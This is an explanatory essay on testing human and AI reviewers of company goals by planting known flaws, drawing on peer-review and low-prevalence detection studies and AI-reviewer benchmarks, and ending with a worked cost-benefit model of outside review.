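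The quickest way to test a reviewer is to plant some goals that the company knows are flawed and see whether the reviewer objects. Engineering colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor by repeating the dust readings, but a company has no similar measurement to repeat for a goal, and it may wait years to learn whether an approved target did harm.

Comparing two reviewers takes less work but is less reliable. A standard way to estimate the total number of flaws is to multiply the two reviewers' counts and divide by the number of flaws both found. In Song's test of AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. That suggests a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102, but Song had planted 150. The estimate assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, so it is too low when they overlook the same things.

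### What journal referees miss

For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) disguised three published medical trials, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each, and sent them to about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

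These figures may make the reviewers look worse than they were. They knew the papers were part of a study, and some may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to justify rejection. Whether they rejected the papers matters more, since every paper deserved rejection. Among reviewers with no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, which had nine major errors, so about a quarter would have let it through.

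The 2008 analysis found that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. Reviewers of goals may therefore miss flaws like the conflict between the valve target and the company's need for two suppliers. Reviewers can also miss a failure of the whole argument. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a test with a fictitious paper in which 68% of reviewers didn't realize that the results didn't support the conclusions.

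Training helped a little. After a one-day workshop or a self-taught course, reviewers found about three major errors in the second paper, while the untrained group found 2.13, but the advantage was no longer clear six months later. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. A company with a weak reviewer will probably do better to replace the reviewer than to pay for training.

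### AI models and altered papers

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Each edit left contradictory evidence elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could find the error. For example, an abstract might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still gave 2.25. Two freely downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers. An error counted as found only if the review identified where it was and what was wrong.

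The models found 12.1% of the errors. Telling them to check the abstract's numbers against the tables, and the text against the figures, raised this to 22.2%. With ordinary instructions, neither model noticed any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend.

The models scored the unaltered papers almost the same regardless of how human reviewers had rated them. Human reviewers had given the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. The models, given only the text, scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Half of these text-only reviews described figures that the model had not received, so a detailed report is weak evidence that a reviewer looked at the material.

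Newer models do much better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, following a structured procedure, found 72.7% of general errors in astrophysics papers and 84.4% in machine learning papers. Two freely available systems built to review machine learning papers found under 3% of all the planted errors, even in their own field. So a company can't infer much about its own AI reviewer from another one's success.

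Detection also depends on the kind of error. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system caught only 27% of errors that altered a paper's finding, result or conclusion, though it ran on a small model. Some of its failures were errors it had logged but left out of the final review, so the director should ask for an AI reviewer's working notes as well as its verdict.

Together, the systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Seven is a small number, but the valve target also omits repair costs. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the best systems may have found more errors partly because they raised more objections.

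### Why rare flaws are easier to miss

A reviewer who does well on a paper with nine errors may do worse in ordinary work, where most goals are sound. Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

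Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

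| | Normal work | Laboratory session |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so those seven were not too faint to see. The radiologists knew the session was a test, which could also have changed how they read. But that would explain the laboratory result only if it made them more careful in an exercise than with what they thought were real patients.

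*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts in the evidence people demanded, so the average shift is probably too high. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that people miss rare targets because their attention drifts.

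These experiments didn't test goal review, and their participants viewed thousands of images, whereas an accountant reads a few dozen files. But an accountant who has approved 30 targets in a row may well want stronger evidence before objecting to the next one. If so, a test in which half the files are flawed will overstate how many flaws the accountant catches in normal work. An AI reviewer that starts a new conversation for each goal presumably avoids this problem, because it hasn't seen the earlier approvals.

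Planting flaws might also make reviewers more alert. Many countries require airports to insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and to tell screeners straight away when they spot one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a simple version in which students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Extra planted targets helped the students find the rare real ones without raising more false alarms. But when every planted target was a T, the students got no better at finding an O. Similarly, if a company plants only false supplier margins, its reviewer might get better at checking margins but no better at noticing pollution.

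Other results are less favorable. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planted targets with a second reader in a laboratory version of cancer screening. Planting led people to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, and it did not convincingly improve their ability to tell targets from non-targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar drawback of inserting bursts of common targets. It is safer to use planted goals to measure a reviewer, without relying on them to improve the reviewer's performance.

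Caruso and colleagues found a stronger bias in experiments that gave feedback after every image, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. When the accountant misses a planted flaw, the company should tell them promptly, but it needn't tell them each time they approve something correctly.

### How to plant a flawed goal

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) built a test from 713 pairs, each consisting of a paper and an error planted in it. They wanted each error to be well defined, challenging and relevant to the paper, with no accidental clues to give it away. These are good standards for a planted goal too, but harder to meet than for a planted error.

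Someone can plant a numerical error by changing one figure so that it contradicts another. A flawed goal is harder to plant, because whether it is flawed can depend on what the company wants, and a reviewer who approves it might have a reasonable defense. The file therefore needs evidence that settles the answer, such as a supplier's accounts or a written list of aims. It also needs a convincing case for the goal, with forecasts and progress reports that fit together. If the planted file is less detailed than the others, the reviewer may recognize it as a test without noticing the flaw.

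The company could plant each of the flaws in the valve target like this:

| Flaw | How to plant it | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Something left out | Remove the limit on failures from an old target | Repair records |
| False premise | Overstate suppliers' margins in the case for the target | Suppliers' accounts |
| Changed circumstances | Resubmit last year's target after a foundry fire | Current market reports |
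| Conflict with other aims | Allow the agent to give every order to one supplier | A written aim to keep two |
| Harm to outsiders | Set a price that leaves no money for legal waste disposal | Disposal costs and the law |

The best test cases are probably targets that the company approved and later regretted, with everything written since removed. Similarly, some of the cancers that Evans and colleagues planted came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally passed as normal. Such flaws have already fooled someone, whereas an invented flaw is limited to what its author can imagine.

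The drawback is that a reviewer may recognize an old case. Some of the BMJ reviewers searched for the papers and found that they came from published articles. A few then assumed the papers must be good, while others looked harder for errors. In a test for AI reviewers, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) avoids this by inserting artificial contradictions, which a model can't find directly by searching online. A mixture of disguised old goals and invented ones would address both problems.

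A planted goal must never reach the purchasing agent, which might carry it out. The head of finance should keep a sealed list of the planted goals and intercept any that the accountant approves. The accountant should know from the start that some files will be tests, but not which ones. Evans and colleagues had the radiologists' consent, and none reported recognizing a planted case.

Someone also has to play the principal, perhaps a manager from another division who submits the goal and argues for it when the accountant objects. This tests deference as well as detection, because an accountant may find the flaw and then withdraw the objection under pressure. The company should score the result by Alharbi's rule, which counts a catch only if the review identifies the actual flaw. Rejecting a target because the spreadsheet is untidy would not count.

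Five planted flawed goals are enough to detect a reviewer who approves everything, because a reviewer who catches half of all flaws would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time. Ranking good reviewers takes more, since even if a reviewer catches five out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

### Records to keep

Planted goals show whether the accountant can find a flaw, but the company also needs to know what happens to real objections. The head of finance could keep these records:

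| Record | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Verdicts before and after seeing the director's reasons | The reviewer gives way too easily |
| Objections raised, with the evidence for each | The objections are vague or trivial |
| Objections overruled and later borne out | The director ignores good advice |
| Approved goals that later went wrong | The reviewer misses flaws |

Suppose the accountant raises 20 objections over several years. The director accepts eight and overrules 12, and five of the 12 turn out to be right. The director is rejecting a lot of good advice, and a more skilled accountant won't fix that. If the accountant instead drops 12 objections after reading the director's reasons, but can name a new fact that changed their mind for only three of them, the problem is more likely to be the accountant's deference to the director.

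The accountant should say what would make them withdraw an objection, and also what would confirm it and by when, such as "two suppliers will ask for a higher price by October." Someone other than the accountant or the director should judge whether that has happened, because both have a reputation to protect.

The records will still have gaps. The eight accepted objections could all have been false alarms, since the director dropped those targets before anyone could see how they turned out. An approved goal can also do damage that nobody traces to it, so the true number of missed flaws may be higher than the count.

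### Whether the review pays for itself

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of the goals that come up for review are flawed, and each uncaught flaw costs $5 million, the amount the company would pay in a year if one extra valve in 60 failed. A review costs $20,000, including the accountant's $5,000 fee and staff time spent collecting records and testing valves. The accountant objects to 15% of sound goals, and each of these false alarms costs $50,000 in checks and delays.

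The average gain from one review is:

net gain = p × d × h × L − c − (1 − p) × f × A

Here p is the share of goals that are flawed, d is how much the outsider raises the detection rate, h is the share of correct objections that the director heeds, and L is the loss from a flaw. c is the cost of the review, f is the false alarm rate, and A is the cost of a false alarm.

In the joint-miss formula, an outside reviewer raised detection by 20 percentage points when the correlation between the reviewer's misses and the director's was 0.4, and by 10 points when it was 0.8. The table combines the 0.4 correlation with a director who acts on every objection, and the 0.8 correlation with a director who acts on half of them.

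| | 20 points added, all heeded | 10 points added, half heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost of the review | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | $6,750 | $6,750 |
| Net gain | $73,250 | −$1,750 |

In the second case, the review costs slightly more than it saves. This assumes that the company spends $50,000 checking each false alarm, even if the director eventually rejects it. If the director ignored half of the false alarms at no cost, the review would save a net $1,625.

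To see which inputs matter most, start with the better case and halve them one at a time:

| Input halved | Net gain |
|---|---|
| None | $73,250 |
| Share of goals that are flawed | $22,875 |
| Detection the outsider adds | $23,250 |
| Share of objections heeded | $23,250 |
| Loss from a flaw | $23,250 |
| False alarm rate or cost | $76,625 |
| Cost of the review | $83,250 |

The first four matter far more than the price of the review. The company has little control over how much a flaw costs, but it can choose a reviewer with different blind spots and make the director answer objections. The review breaks even when it raises the share of flaws that somebody catches and acts on by 5.35 percentage points.

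A better reviewer can be worth a much higher price if the director heeds its objections. Paying an extra $20,000 to raise detection by 5 points avoids another $25,000 in losses if the director heeds every objection, but only $12,500 if the director heeds half. In the second case, the company would do better to keep the cheaper reviewer and get the director to heed more objections.

To estimate the added detection, the company would have to give the planted goals to its directors too, since it gains only when the reviewer catches flaws that they would have missed. But a director judging somebody else's planted goal has no promise to the board to defend, so the test may make directors look better at self-review than they are. Testing also adds to the cost of review. Five planted goals at $20,000 each, spread over 40 real reviews, add $2,500 per real review, not counting the work of preparing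 the planted goals.

### When a flaw could ruin the company

The calculation puts the cost of every flaw at $5 million. If one flaw in 100 instead led to a $500 million disaster, such as a valve failure that floods a hospital, the average loss from a flaw would rise to $9.95 million. Even if the review added 10 percentage points of detection and only half its objections were heeded, it would avoid $49,750 in losses, $23,000 more than it costs. It would break even if about one flaw in 1,400 led to such a disaster.

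The review pays for itself only if the outsider can catch the disastrous flaws. If the outsider and the director both miss them, the review avoids only $24,750 in losses, $2,000 less than it costs. An outsider could easily have a good average detection rate on ordinary goals and still miss these flaws, especially since AI-written programs failed together more often on unusual inputs. With these numbers, a disastrous flaw comes up in only one review in 1,000, so the company's own records will probably never contain one, and the company would have to plant some to test whether the outsider catches them.

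An average also understates how bad a disaster is for a company that can't survive it. A company that survives a $5 million loss can make the money back on later projects, but a bankrupt company can't. Its owners might reasonably pay for a review that loses a little money on average, much as they pay for fire insurance, provided they have tested whether the reviewer can detect a problem that would bankrupt the company.
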